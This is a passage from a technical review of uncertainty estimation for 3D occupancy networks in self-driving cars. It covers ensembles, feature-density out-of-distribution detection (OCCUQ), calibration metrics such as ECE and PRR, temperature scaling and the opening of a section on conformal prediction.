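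During training, each of PaSCo's three subnetworks receives a different scan and learns to produce the map for that scan. The features of all three scans pass through shared layers together, and each subnetwork then has its own output layers. The other two scans don't help a subnetwork predict its own map, which encourages the three to work independently. On the road, all three receive the same scan, each with a slightly different rotation and shift, and produce three maps in one pass. Each subnetwork lists its objects in an arbitrary order, so PaSCo pairs the objects that overlap most before averaging the maps.

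The three-subnetwork version has 120 million parameters, compared with 111 million for a single network and 333 million for an ensemble of three. The saving in time over the ensemble is much smaller. The three-subnetwork version takes 1.32 seconds per scan on the SemanticKITTI dataset, compared with 0.67 for the single network and 1.69 for the ensemble. The subnetworks also share the capacity of one network. The mIoU rose from 28.2% with one subnetwork to 30.1% with three, then fell to 29.4% with four.

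Cao and colleagues use the highest class probability of the averaged map as their confidence score, and they note that it does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In their figures, uncertainty is high at the edges of roads and sidewalks, where LiDAR points are sparse, and in large areas that the scan missed. All of these also occur on familiar streets. They also tested PaSCo on scans with eight simulated corruptions, including fog and wet ground. On seven of the eight, PaSCo's voxel confidence matched its accuracy more closely than an ensemble's or Monte Carlo dropout's did. This is evidence that the score helps identify likely errors, but the test did not measure whether it separates corrupted scans from clean ones.

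Averaging several outputs does not in itself measure how familiar an input is. Duan and colleagues, for example, average the output branches of VoxSAOR to cope with aleatoric uncertainty.

### How common were these features in training?

A network can also compare an input with the training data directly. The comparison uses features, the numbers computed just before the output layer, because a small turn of the camera changes almost every pixel and distances between raw images therefore mean little. Mukhoti and colleagues pass the training data through the trained network again, record the features and fit one Gaussian distribution to each class. The weighted sum of these Gaussians gives the feature density at any point. Low density therefore suggests an unfamiliar input. Adding that input to the training set would raise the density around it, just as it should lower the epistemic uncertainty.

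An invented example with a single feature shows how density differs from entropy. Suppose "empty" voxels have feature values around 0 and "car" voxels have values around 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The probability of "car" then follows from the two curves:

| Feature value | Probability of "car" | Entropy (bits) | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
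| 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −5.4 |
| 12 | almost 1 | almost 0 | −19.6 |

At a value of 12, the classifier is practically certain of "car" because 12 is much closer to 6 than to 0, although no training example came anywhere near 12. The low density there shows that the input is unfamiliar. At a value of 3, the entropy is at its maximum, while the density is only moderately low. Mukhoti and colleagues use density to judge familiarity, and use entropy to measure ambiguity only where the density is high.

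The method needs one network and one forward pass. It reached an AUROC of 97.9% in the test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, about the same as the five-member ensemble. The softmax entropy of a single network reached 94.4%.

### Feature collapse

Feature density cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if the network gives both the same features. This problem is known as feature collapse. It can occur because a classifier can discard any information it does not need to separate its training classes. If wheels are enough to identify the vehicles in the training set, the network may discard other information about them, and an unfamiliar machine on wheels could get the same features as an ordinary truck.

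van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

The usual remedy is to require that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′, the feature extractor f should satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition:

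a × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ b × distance(x, x′)

The constants a and b are positive. The lower bound keeps different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. The upper bound keeps small input changes, such as slight camera noise, from moving the features far.

Residual blocks and spectral normalisation help to meet the condition. A residual block, or skip connection, outputs its input x plus a learned change g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weights so that the layer can stretch distances by no more than a chosen factor. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the block multiplies distances by something between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 for one block and 0.03 to 7.6 over five, so the guarantee weakens with depth. Engineers may also allow factors above 1, for which this argument gives no lower bound. *Function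 Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports tests with a coefficient of 3.

It is not clear how much residual blocks and spectral normalisation each contribute to detection. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two distance-based methods on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Both methods reached an AUROC of about 96% when the network had these two features. Without them, one fell to 88% and the other to 50%, which is no better than guessing, although both still classified about 94% of the familiar images correctly. However, the versions without these features used a different type of network with no skip connections. *Function Space Diversity* kept a residual network and switched only the normalisation on and off, which made little difference to detection. The skip connections may therefore account for most of the improvement.

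### Feature density in an occupancy network

*OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) brought this method to 3D occupancy prediction. It keeps SurroundOcc's backbone, the part that computes the 3D features, but replaces the small output head with five layers that have skip connections and spectral normalisation. The new head computes 32 features for each voxel of the finest grid and then the usual 17 class scores.

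After training the network, Heidrich and colleagues passed the training set through it again and fitted one Gaussian to the features of each class, including "empty". They used up to 200 million randomly chosen voxels per class. Each Gaussian has a 32-number mean and a 32 × 32 covariance matrix, so the 17 Gaussians contain 17,952 numbers in total, compared with about 180 million parameters in the network. Fitting the Gaussians requires no examples of fog, faults or other unfamiliar input.

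On the road, the density of a voxel with features z is

q(z) = Σ w_c × N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where w_c is the weight of class c and N is the Gaussian with that class's mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. A low log density stands for high epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy serves as the aleatoric estimate. To score a whole scene, Heidrich and colleagues average over the 640,000 voxels. Most of these are empty, so the scene score mainly reflects how familiar the features of empty space are. A car fills roughly a hundred voxels, too few to move such an average much, and whether the voxel scores can pick out unknown objects is a separate matter.

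Only the head has spectral normalisation. Heidrich and colleagues assume that the lower bound holds for the backbone because it contains residual connections and its output responds to changes in the images. This assumption let them leave most of SurroundOcc's design unchanged, and accuracy stayed about the same (an mIoU of 21.0%, compared with 20.8% for the base model). But the lower bound cannot hold for all inputs. Six images contain about 26 million colour values and a voxel has only 32 features, so many different sets of images must give that voxel the same features. The method only needs the backbone to give the unfamiliar inputs that matter different features from familiar inputs. The head cannot ensure this, because it cannot restore information that the backbone has lost.

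### Telling corrupted frames from clean ones

Heidrich and colleagues trained on nuScenes and used its 6,019 validation frames as the familiar examples. The unfamiliar ones came from a corrupted copy of the same dataset that Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, had made to test object detectors. It contains ten kinds of corruption at three severities. The OCCUQ tests use five of them, which Heidrich and colleagues list with their code:

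| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (visibility) | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snow (snowfall per hour) | 5 mm | 35 mm | 70 mm |
| Missing camera (chance of losing an image) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Brightness (amount added) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Motion blur (standard deviation of the jitter) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Some of these frames are impossible to detect because they are identical to clean ones. If each of six cameras loses its image independently with a probability of 0.2, no images are lost in about 26% of the frames. Even a perfect detector would therefore reach an AUROC of only about 87% for missing cameras at the lowest severity.

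Averaged over the 15 combinations of corruption and severity, feature density did best:

| Score | Scene AUROC | Scene FPR95 | Time per frame | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 54.12% | 95.06% | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Highest class probability, one network | 55.42% | 87.71% | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 63.03% | 87.44% | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB |
| Ensemble of three | 68.46% | 76.64% | 1.26 s | 21.3 GB |
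| Ensemble of five | 69.58% | 74.89% | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB |
| Feature density (OCCUQ) | 80.17% | 56.39% | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB |

A car at 50 km/h travels about 6 m in 0.45 seconds and 29 m in 2.11 seconds. The ensemble takes five times as long as one network, so running it on five graphics cards in parallel could shorten that time, but would need five times the hardware. OCCUQ's speed depends on an efficient implementation. Computing the densities alone could take more than a second per frame with a standard software routine, and Heidrich and colleagues rewrote that step to take about 10 milliseconds. When they refitted the Gaussians with the published code, the results hardly changed (AUROC 80.15%, FPR95 56.18%).

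OCCUQ does not state which class counts as positive for its FPR95. For its metrics it cites *OpenOOD*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, which treats familiar samples as positive. If OCCUQ follows that convention, the alarm misses 56% of the corrupted frames, whereas under the opposite convention it raises a false alarm on 56% of the clean ones. Either rate would be too high for a monitor that relied on single frames.

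The average also conceals large differences. Heavy snow separated almost completely from clean frames, so other combinations must have scored below 80%.

The comparison with ensembles may overstate the advantage of feature density. For ensembles and dropout, Heidrich and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes the ordinary ambiguity of hidden voxels. Mutual information would have removed much of that ambiguity, but they do not report it. Ensembles also produce a better map, with an mIoU of 22.1% for five members against 21.0% for OCCUQ. Still, OCCUQ's detection lead of more than ten points is large, and it needs only about a fifth of the ensemble's computing time and memory.

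The poor result for softmax entropy agrees with what Mukhoti and colleagues saw on images of clothing. On the coarsest of the network's four output grids, the AUROC for entropy was slightly below 50%. Corrupted frames therefore tended to have lower entropy than clean ones, and a monitor based on entropy alone would have rated them as slightly safer.

Heidrich and colleagues also varied their design. Feature density worked better on finer grids:

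| Grid | Features per voxel | Scene AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 × 2 | 256 | 58.00% |
| 50 × 50 × 4 | 128 | 72.01% |
| 100 × 100 × 8 | 64 | 75.59% |
| 200 × 200 × 16 | 32 | 80.17% |

They suggest that smaller voxels are less ambiguous and therefore easier to describe with one Gaussian per class. But finer grids also have fewer features, and Gaussians are easier to fit in 32 dimensions than in 256. The finest grid also averages over 640,000 voxels instead of 800, which smooths out more noise. The test changes all of these at once, so it cannot show which one matters.

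OCCUQ concludes that skip connections in the head are crucial. They raised the AUROC from 67.4% to 80.2% with five layers, but lowered it slightly, from 77.0% to 75.8%, with three. This fits the idea that skip connections counteract a loss of information that grows with depth. The published comparisons do not include a head without spectral normalisation, so how much spectral normalisation contributes in OCCUQ is unknown.

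Corrupted frames are not necessarily outside an ODD. A manufacturer might permit driving in fog with 300 m of visibility, and a camera can fail on a permitted road in good weather. The corruptions are also simulated, so they may not represent real weather accurately.

### Locating the fault

A planner would benefit from a signal that shows which part of the map has become unreliable. To test this, Heidrich and colleagues corrupted only one of the six cameras, the front one. Feature density then had an AUROC of just 57.81% and an FPR95 of 93.60%, compared with 50% and 95% for a score that carries no information. The ensemble of five had an AUROC of 55.26%, and softmax entropy 50.01%.

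Averaging helps explain why a score can work for a whole scene but fail for a single region. If a corruption shifts every voxel's score by a tenth of the usual spread between voxels, and the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC for a single voxel is only 53%. The mean score of 400 such voxels would reach 92% if the voxels varied independently. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, so the real gain is smaller, but averaging a weak signal over the whole scene can still make it usable.

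When only one camera fails, most voxels keep their normal scores. The paper does not specify which voxels enter the regional score. If the score is a mean over the whole scene, corrupting the front camera would shift it perhaps a sixth as much as corrupting all six. If corrupting all six gave an AUROC of 80%, corrupting only the front camera would then give about 56%, close to the published result. A score restricted to the area in front of the vehicle might then do much better. If the score already covers only that area, the result is more worrying, because density would be responding only weakly even where the images are bad. The network may also blur the boundary of the fault, since the views of neighbouring cameras overlap and the network's 3D layers mix the features of adjacent voxels.

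Marking individual voxels as unfamiliar would also require a threshold for each voxel. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* derives one from the chi-squared distribution. It measures the squared distance of a feature vector from the centre of each Gaussian, scaled by that Gaussian's spread, and checks whether the result fits the distribution. With 32 features that really were Gaussian, 5% of familiar voxels would have a squared distance above about 46. In a grid of 640,000 voxels, this would falsely mark 32,000 in an ordinary frame, so a usable monitor would have to look for clusters of marked voxels.

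A figure in the OCCUQ paper is more encouraging. At a construction site, density marks traffic cones and rare road signs as uncertain, while the other scores do not. But one selected scene is weak evidence, and it shows objects that are rare in the training data, not a damaged camera. For now, OCCUQ's results support an alarm for the whole frame much better than a map of where the problem lies. A simpler check could find some of these faults anyway. For instance, software doesn't need a neural network to detect that a camera has stopped delivering images.

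### Unfamiliar features and wrong predictions

The corruptions in the OCCUQ tests made frames less familiar on average and lowered the network's average IoU from 32.9% to 24.2%. The scene AUROC does not measure whether density would identify the network's errors.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this for networks that label each pixel of an image. They trained the networks on simulated midday drives, then tested them with the sun lower and rain added. The AUROC here is the chance that a wrongly labelled pixel has a higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one. It was 85.4% for softmax entropy, 86.3% for an ensemble, and 46.7% for Mukhoti and colleagues' density method, which is slightly worse than guessing. On street photographs with artificial corruptions, the density method reached 73.1%, still behind entropy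 at 81.5%.

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one for detecting corrupted frames. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain a lot of information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. Evening light, for example, can change the features of a road surface that the network still labels correctly. Density then correctly marks the road as unfamiliar, but this doesn't help find mislabeled pixels.

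Their test used images instead of voxels. Heidrich and colleagues have not published the corresponding figure for OCCUQ, but they do use the scene's density to adjust the network's confidence from frame to frame. That adjustment applies to the whole frame, so the class probabilities still have to indicate which voxels within it are likely to be wrong.

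## Do an occupancy network's confidence scores match how often it is right?

An occupancy network's confidence in a voxel is usually the highest class probability it outputs there. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the share of correct predictions. In a well-calibrated map, about 80% of the voxels with a confidence of 0.8 have the right label. Camera-based networks are far more confident than their accuracy justifies, but the usual measure of calibration understates the problem because most of the grid is empty.

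### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts voxels into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of voxels in bin m and N is the total number of voxels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use 15 bins in *Reliable and Calibrated Semantic Occupancy Prediction by Hybrid Uncertainty Learning*. They report a geometric ECE, which considers only whether a voxel is filled or empty, and a semantic ECE, which also considers its class.

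The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures whether wrong predictions have lower confidence than correct ones. To compute it, testers reject predictions one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plot the share of the original errors that remain. Rejecting in random order gives a straight line with an area of 0.5 under it. An ideal ranking rejects all the errors first, which gives the smallest possible area. The PRR shows how far the network gets from random to ideal:

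PRR = (A_random − A_network) / (A_random − A_ideal)

Suppose a network makes ten predictions and two are wrong. In the ideal ranking, those two have the lowest confidence and are rejected first, which gives an area of 0.1. If they instead have the lowest and fourth-lowest confidence, the area is 0.2. The PRR is then (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.1), or 75%.

A network can do well on ECE and badly on PRR, or the reverse. Suppose eight of its ten predictions are correct. If all ten have a confidence of 0.8, ECE is zero because the confidence matches the accuracy, but PRR is also zero because the scores don't separate the errors from the correct predictions. If the correct predictions have a confidence of 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.98, PRR is 100% but ECE is 18.8%. A planner that weighs the probability of a collision against the downsides of braking needs good calibration, while a monitor that only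 picks out the least certain voxels needs a good ranking.

### How empty space hides errors

ECE counts every voxel equally. Su and colleagues report that 92.91% of voxels in SemanticKITTI are empty. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on the empty voxels but has a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.4 on the filled ones. The gap of 40 percentage points affects 7.09% of the grid, so the ECE is 0.0709 × 0.4, or about 2.8%. This looks small even though the network is wrong about 60% of the filled voxels.

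Cao and colleagues therefore compute ECE separately for empty and non-empty voxels and average the two values. In the example, the average is 20%. Duan and colleagues use the same method and report an ECE of 23.1% for SGN, a camera-based occupancy network, on the SemanticKITTI validation set. Wang and colleagues, who count all voxels together, report a semantic ECE of 5.69% for SGN on the same data. The two groups used different versions of the network, with mIoUs of 14.6% and 15.5%, but this small difference is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap in ECE.

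Part of a high averaged ECE can come from splitting the voxels by their true labels. Suppose a network gives 100 voxels a confidence of 0.8 for "empty", and 80 of them are empty. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But if testers split the voxels by true label, the network's accuracy is 100% on the 80 empty voxels and zero on the 20 filled ones. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 20 and 80 points, which average to 50 points. ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they are computed in the same way.

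Both versions of ECE also treat the labels as correct, although *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* (2026) points to severe noise in existing benchmarks. If a network is 95% confident that the space behind a moving car is empty but the labels contain a ghost trail there, ECE counts this as overconfidence.

### Cameras are worse calibrated than LiDAR

Wang and colleagues ran ten published networks on the SemanticKITTI validation set. They could not compute geometric scores for one of the LiDAR networks, SCPNet, because it outputs no confidence for empty voxels. The other nine had these geometric scores:

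| Network | Sensor | IoU | ECE | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCNet | LiDAR | 50.75% | 0.97% | 42.92% |
| LMSCNet | LiDAR | 54.91% | 0.67% | 48.01% |
| JS3C-Net | LiDAR | 53.08% | 1.64% | 37.04% |
| SSC-RS | LiDAR | 58.62% | 0.72% | 44.29% |
| MonoScene | Camera | 36.79% | 5.95% | 38.39% |
| TPVFormer | Camera | 35.62% | 6.32% | 32.10% |
| NDCScene | Camera | 37.24% | 6.45% | 40.17% |
| VoxFormer | Camera | 43.96% | 5.02% | 36.56% |
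| SGN | Camera | 45.45% | 4.85% | 39.78% |

A rough calculation suggests that SGN's ECE of 4.85% is close to the worst it could have through overconfidence. If 7.09% of voxels are filled and SGN misses about as many filled voxels as it wrongly adds, its IoU of 45.45% means that it gets about 5.3% of all voxels wrong. A network with that error rate and 100% confidence everywhere would have an ECE of 5.3%. By the same calculation, LMSCNet gets about 4.1% of voxels wrong, but its ECE is only 0.67%. LMSCNet's confidence therefore reflects its errors much better than SGN's does, although the two networks have fairly similar error rates.

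Camera and LiDAR networks differ less in ranking (PRR) than in calibration (ECE). All five camera networks have a higher ECE than every LiDAR network in the table, but NDCScene, SGN and MonoScene have a higher PRR than JS3C-Net. Greater accuracy also does not guarantee a better ranking. SCPNet had the highest mIoU of the ten networks, 35.06%, but the lowest semantic PRR, 38.35%.

LiDAR networks may also benefit because the labels are made from accumulated LiDAR scans, while a camera network has to predict surfaces as a different sensor recorded them. This difference directly affects accuracy, but it does not make the overconfidence unavoidable, because a network can learn from the same labels how often its predictions are wrong.

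### Teaching the network which voxels are hard

Wang and colleagues also developed ReliOcc, a training method that adds a small branch to an existing network. ReliOcc trains this branch to predict an uncertainty σ for each voxel, using two additional losses.

For the absolute uncertainty loss, ReliOcc adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the voxel's class scores, turns them into probabilities, and compares these with the true label. When the correct class has the highest score, noise usually raises the loss, so the branch learns to predict a small σ. When a wrong class has the highest score, noise may bring the correct class closer to it, so a larger σ can lower the loss. Wang and colleagues found that once σ becomes small, it tends to stop improving.

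The relative uncertainty loss compares voxels with one another. ReliOcc pairs each voxel i with a random voxel j and blends their features:

blend = λ × features_i + (1 − λ) × features_j, where λ = σ_i / (σ_i + σ_j)

The network must then recognise both labels from the blend. It can recognise an easy voxel from a small share of the blend but needs a larger share for a hard one, so the branch can lower the loss by giving the harder voxel a larger σ. Each voxel's share depends only on the ratio of the two σ values, so learning can continue when both are small. For example, values of 0.3 and 0.1 give the hard voxel 75% of the blend, and so do 0.03 and 0.01.

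In this version of ReliOcc, σ serves only to shape the training. The finished network runs as before, and its confidence still comes from the class probabilities. Both base networks improved:

| Network | mIoU | Geometric ECE | Geometric PRR | Semantic ECE | Semantic PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxFormer | 13.17% | 5.02% | 36.56% | 5.90% | 42.97% |
| VoxFormer with ReliOcc | 13.43% | 2.57% | 44.58% | 2.84% | 47.75% |
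| SGN | 15.52% | 4.85% | 39.78% | 5.69% | 44.72% |
| SGN with ReliOcc | 15.65% | 3.07% | 49.61% | 3.75% | 50.72% |

With ReliOcc, SGN's confidence scores rank its errors better than those of any of the LiDAR networks, but its geometric ECE is almost twice that of the worst-calibrated LiDAR network. On VoxFormer, ReliOcc's absolute loss alone lowered geometric ECE to 4.62% and its relative loss alone lowered it to 4.31%, while using both lowered it to 2.57%. Monte Carlo dropout with 40 passes had almost no effect on VoxFormer's geometric ECE and slightly worsened SGN's.

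These results concern likely errors on familiar roads and are no evidence that σ would rise on an unfamiliar input.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence without retraining the network. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) argued for using it with deep networks. The method divides all class scores by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 for "empty" and 0.1 for "car" become 0.75 and 0.25.

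Engineers choose T using labelled data held out from training. They usually pick the value that minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct class (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). Fitting a single number carries little risk of overfitting. Changing T does not alter the order of the classes within a voxel, so the predicted labels and the IoU stay the same.

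Wang and colleagues applied temperature scaling and several more flexible methods to the finished VoxFormer network:

| Correction | Geometric ECE | Geometric PRR | Semantic ECE | Semantic PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02% | 36.56% | 5.90% | 42.97% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.28% | 33.59% | 2.61% | 43.63% |
| Depth-aware scaling | 1.63% | 30.31% | 2.27% | 41.29% |
| Dirichlet scaling | 2.42% | 42.78% | 2.38% | 48.12% |
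| ReliOcc, applied afterwards | 2.57% | 44.34% | 2.05% | 48.17% |

Temperature scaling more than halved geometric ECE but lowered geometric PRR by three points. On SGN, it likewise reduced geometric ECE from 4.85% to 2.35% and PRR from 39.78% to 37.25%. The confidence values became more accurate on average but worse at separating errors from correct predictions.

At first sight this seems impossible, because the same T applies to every voxel. With only two classes, it would be. A voxel's confidence would then depend only on the difference between two scores, and dividing all such differences by T would preserve their order. With more classes, the confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives the condition under which two inputs swap places. Here is an invented example with two voxels:

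| Voxel | Most probable class | Other classes | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Empty", 0.90 | Ten classes with 0.01 each | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| B | "Car", 0.80 | "Empty", 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

As the temperature rises, each of the ten small probabilities in voxel A grows, and together they take a large share from "empty". If A is correct and B is wrong, temperature scaling has moved the wrong prediction above the correct one in the confidence ranking, which lowers the PRR.

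SemanticKITTI has one "empty" class and 19 filled ones, which could explain why the geometric ranking got worse while the semantic ranking improved slightly. A higher temperature moves all 20 classes towards equal probability, so if the geometric score adds up the filled classes, their total tends towards 95%. Correct predictions of "empty" could therefore lose confidence faster than wrong predictions of "filled". Wang and colleagues report the decline but do not test this explanation.

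Such swaps are generally uncommon. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue that this kind of calibration rarely changes the ranking much, and that a real improvement requires a score that uses more information about the input. The table partly supports them. When applied to an already trained network, ReliOcc uses the learned σ to set a separate temperature for each voxel, and its geometric PRR is almost 11 points higher than with one fixed temperature. But extra information alone is not enough. Depth-aware scaling adjusts the temperature for distance and has the lowest geometric ECE in the table, yet it also has the lowest PRR, so choosing a method by ECE alone would mean picking the one that is worst at finding errors.

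### A temperature that rises with unfamiliarity

A fixed temperature suits conditions like those in the data used to fit it. If fog makes the network less accurate, the correction may be too weak. Heidrich and colleagues therefore adjust the temperature for each frame, using the average uncertainty that OCCUQ computes from feature density. They call this uncertainty-guided temperature scaling and give the formula

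t_new = t_train × λ(ū_sample − ū_train)

Here t_train is the best fixed temperature, ū_sample is the mean uncertainty of the current frame, ū_train is the mean uncertainty over the training set, and λ is a constant that adjusts for the scale of the uncertainty score. The formula is meant to give less familiar frames a higher temperature and so a lower confidence.

The printed formula must contain an error. For a frame of average familiarity, the bracketed term is zero, so the temperature is zero and dividing by it is undefined. For a more familiar frame, the temperature is negative, which would reverse the order of the classes. A factor of 1 + λ(ū_sample − ū_train) would match the description, since it leaves the temperature unchanged for an average frame, but the paper does not give it.

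Heidrich and colleagues measured ECE on the clean nuScenes validation set and on the same corrupted copies as in their detection tests:

| Network | Temperature | ECE, clean | Mean ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 0.0577 | 0.0646 |
| Base model | Fixed | 0.0280 | 0.0350 |
| Base model | Guided by its own uncertainty | 0.0271 | 0.0343 |
| Ensemble of five | Fixed | 0.0165 | 0.0193 |
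| Ensemble of five | Guided by its own uncertainty | 0.0154 | 0.0173 |
| OCCUQ | Fixed | 0.0284 | 0.0352 |
| OCCUQ | Guided by feature density | 0.0199 | 0.0171 |

Under corruption, using feature density to guide the adjustment of confidence scores cut OCCUQ's ECE by about half, from 0.0352 to 0.0171. The same method barely helped the base model, which is consistent with that model's poor ability to tell corrupted frames from clean ones. The adjustment works only if the uncertainty score changes when conditions do.

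The size of the benefit is less certain. Heidrich and colleagues tuned λ on the clean validation set, so the clean result is probably somewhat optimistic. Under corruption, the ensemble did nearly as well with just a fixed temperature, although it needs about five times the computation. Negative log-likelihood, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, barely improved for OCCUQ under corruption, from 0.288 to 0.282. The probabilities of individual voxels therefore improved much less than one would infer from the halved ECE. The published results do not include PRR, so it is unknown whether the method also ranks errors better.

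### Why ECE can stay flat in bad weather

Wang and colleagues tested SGN, with and without ReliOcc, under simulated dropped frames, fog, rain and strong sunlight, each at two strengths. They adapted the corruptions from code written to test object detectors, according to the earlier version of their paper, *ReliOcc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The scores for the semantic map were:

| Network | Score | Normal conditions | Range over the eight tests |
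|---|---|---|---|
| SGN | mIoU | 15.5% | 10.1–14.7% |
| SGN | ECE | 5.69% | 5.62–6.06% |
| SGN | PRR | 44.7% | 43.4–45.3% |
| SGN with ReliOcc | mIoU | 15.7% | 10.1–15.0% |
| SGN with ReliOcc | ECE | 3.75% | 3.78–4.56% |
| SGN with ReliOcc | PRR | 50.7% | 48.8–50.8% |

<br>

SGN lost up to about a third of its mIoU, but its ECE never rose by more than 0.4 points. In three of the eight tests, ECE was slightly lower than in normal conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that ReliOcc stays reliable as conditions get worse. ReliOcc remains better calibrated than plain SGN throughout, but its advantage in accuracy is at most half a point and disappears in the worst test.

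The empty voxels alone could keep the ECE stable, even if the network did not become less confident as it made more mistakes. Suppose fog made a network mark every voxel as empty. It would still be right about 92.91% of SemanticKITTI's voxels, less than two percentage points below the rough estimate for SGN in normal conditions. If it were also 100% confident everywhere, its ECE would be about 7.1%, not far above SGN's normal 5.69%. If it instead gave every voxel a 92.91% chance of being empty, its ECE would be zero, even though its map would contain no obstacles.

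People and cyclists matter most for safety but have almost no influence on ECE. Su and colleagues found that people make up 0.007% of the voxels in SemanticKITTI and cyclists 0.01%. If a network that was perfectly calibrated on people started missing all of them with complete confidence, its ECE would rise by at most 0.007 percentage points.

Calibration looks much less stable in ordinary image segmentation, where there is no comparable amount of empty space. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on daytime street images in mostly good weather and tested them on real images with fog, rain, snow and darkness. Calibration error rose about 40-fold. Temperature scaling fitted on the original data helped, but the error remained much larger in the new conditions than in the original ones. Empty space may not explain the whole difference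 between the two studies, because Wang and colleagues also used simulated weather and a 3D task.

A low overall ECE is therefore weak evidence of safety. Separate results for filled voxels, each class and different distances would be more informative, especially alongside PRR and the number of missed obstacles. Even then, an average over a test set does not guarantee how often the system's set of possible labels will include the true one. Conformal prediction aims to provide that guarantee.

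A vehicle also cannot use ECE to detect that it has left its ODD, because computing ECE requires the true labels, which the vehicle does not have while driving.

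## What does conformal prediction guarantee for an occupancy map?

Conformal prediction gives each voxel a set of possible labels instead of the single most probable one. It sizes these sets so that they contain the true label at a rate the engineer chooses in advance. The method works with any network, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated. But it needs held-out data that resemble what the vehicle will encounter, and the resemblance may not hold once the vehicle leaves its ODD.

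### From scores to label sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when the network gives a label little probability. A common choice is 1 − p, so a label with a probability of 0.70 scores 0.30.
2. Compute the score of the true label for every example in a calibration set, which consists of labelled data that the network never saw in training.
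3. Sort these N scores. For an error rate α, the cut-off is the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scores and an error rate of 10%, this is 1,000 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score.
4. For a new example, put every label that scores no higher than the cut-off into the prediction set.

If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A voxel with probabilities of 0.70 for "car", 0.20 for "empty" and 0.06 for "truck" then gets the set {car, empty}.

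The guarantee comes from counting. The score of the new example's true label joins the 999 calibration scores, which makes 1,000. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. In general:

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

A poor network satisfies this too, but usually with larger sets.

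The guaranteed probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new examples. A vehicle uses one fixed calibration set, and with 999 scores its actual coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) corrects for this by raising the quantile level by √(ln(1/β) / 2N), where N is the number of scores and β is the accepted risk that the calibration set gives coverage below the target. For β = 5% and 999 scores, this adds 3.9 percentage points and moves the cut-off to the 938th score.

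### Coverage of what?

The basic guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all voxels. About 93% of the voxels in SemanticKITTI are empty, so a method that returned the set {empty} everywhere would exceed a 90% target without showing any obstacles. Su and colleagues came close to this result when they applied standard conformal prediction to OccFormer. The sets contained an average of only 0.10 labels other than "empty" per voxel, and the coverage of individual classes differed from its target by an average of 26 percentage points. Averages over pixels can be just as easy to satisfy. In a test on street images in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024), the network's ordinary output already met a 5% error target, so the method added no labels.

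Class-conditional coverage sets a separate target for each class y:

P(the set contains the true label | the true label is y) ≥ 1 − α_y

To guarantee coverage for each class, engineers compute a separate cut-off from the calibration voxels with that label. The guarantee then holds for people as a class, however rare they are, but it is still an average over scenes. Coverage of 90% for people could mean that the prediction sets include the label "person" for every voxel occupied by a person in nine daylight scenes and for none in a tenth scene at night.

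A planner would benefit most from per-scene coverage, a guarantee for the street ahead. Neither the marginal nor the class-conditional method provides one.

### Two million voxels are not two million samples

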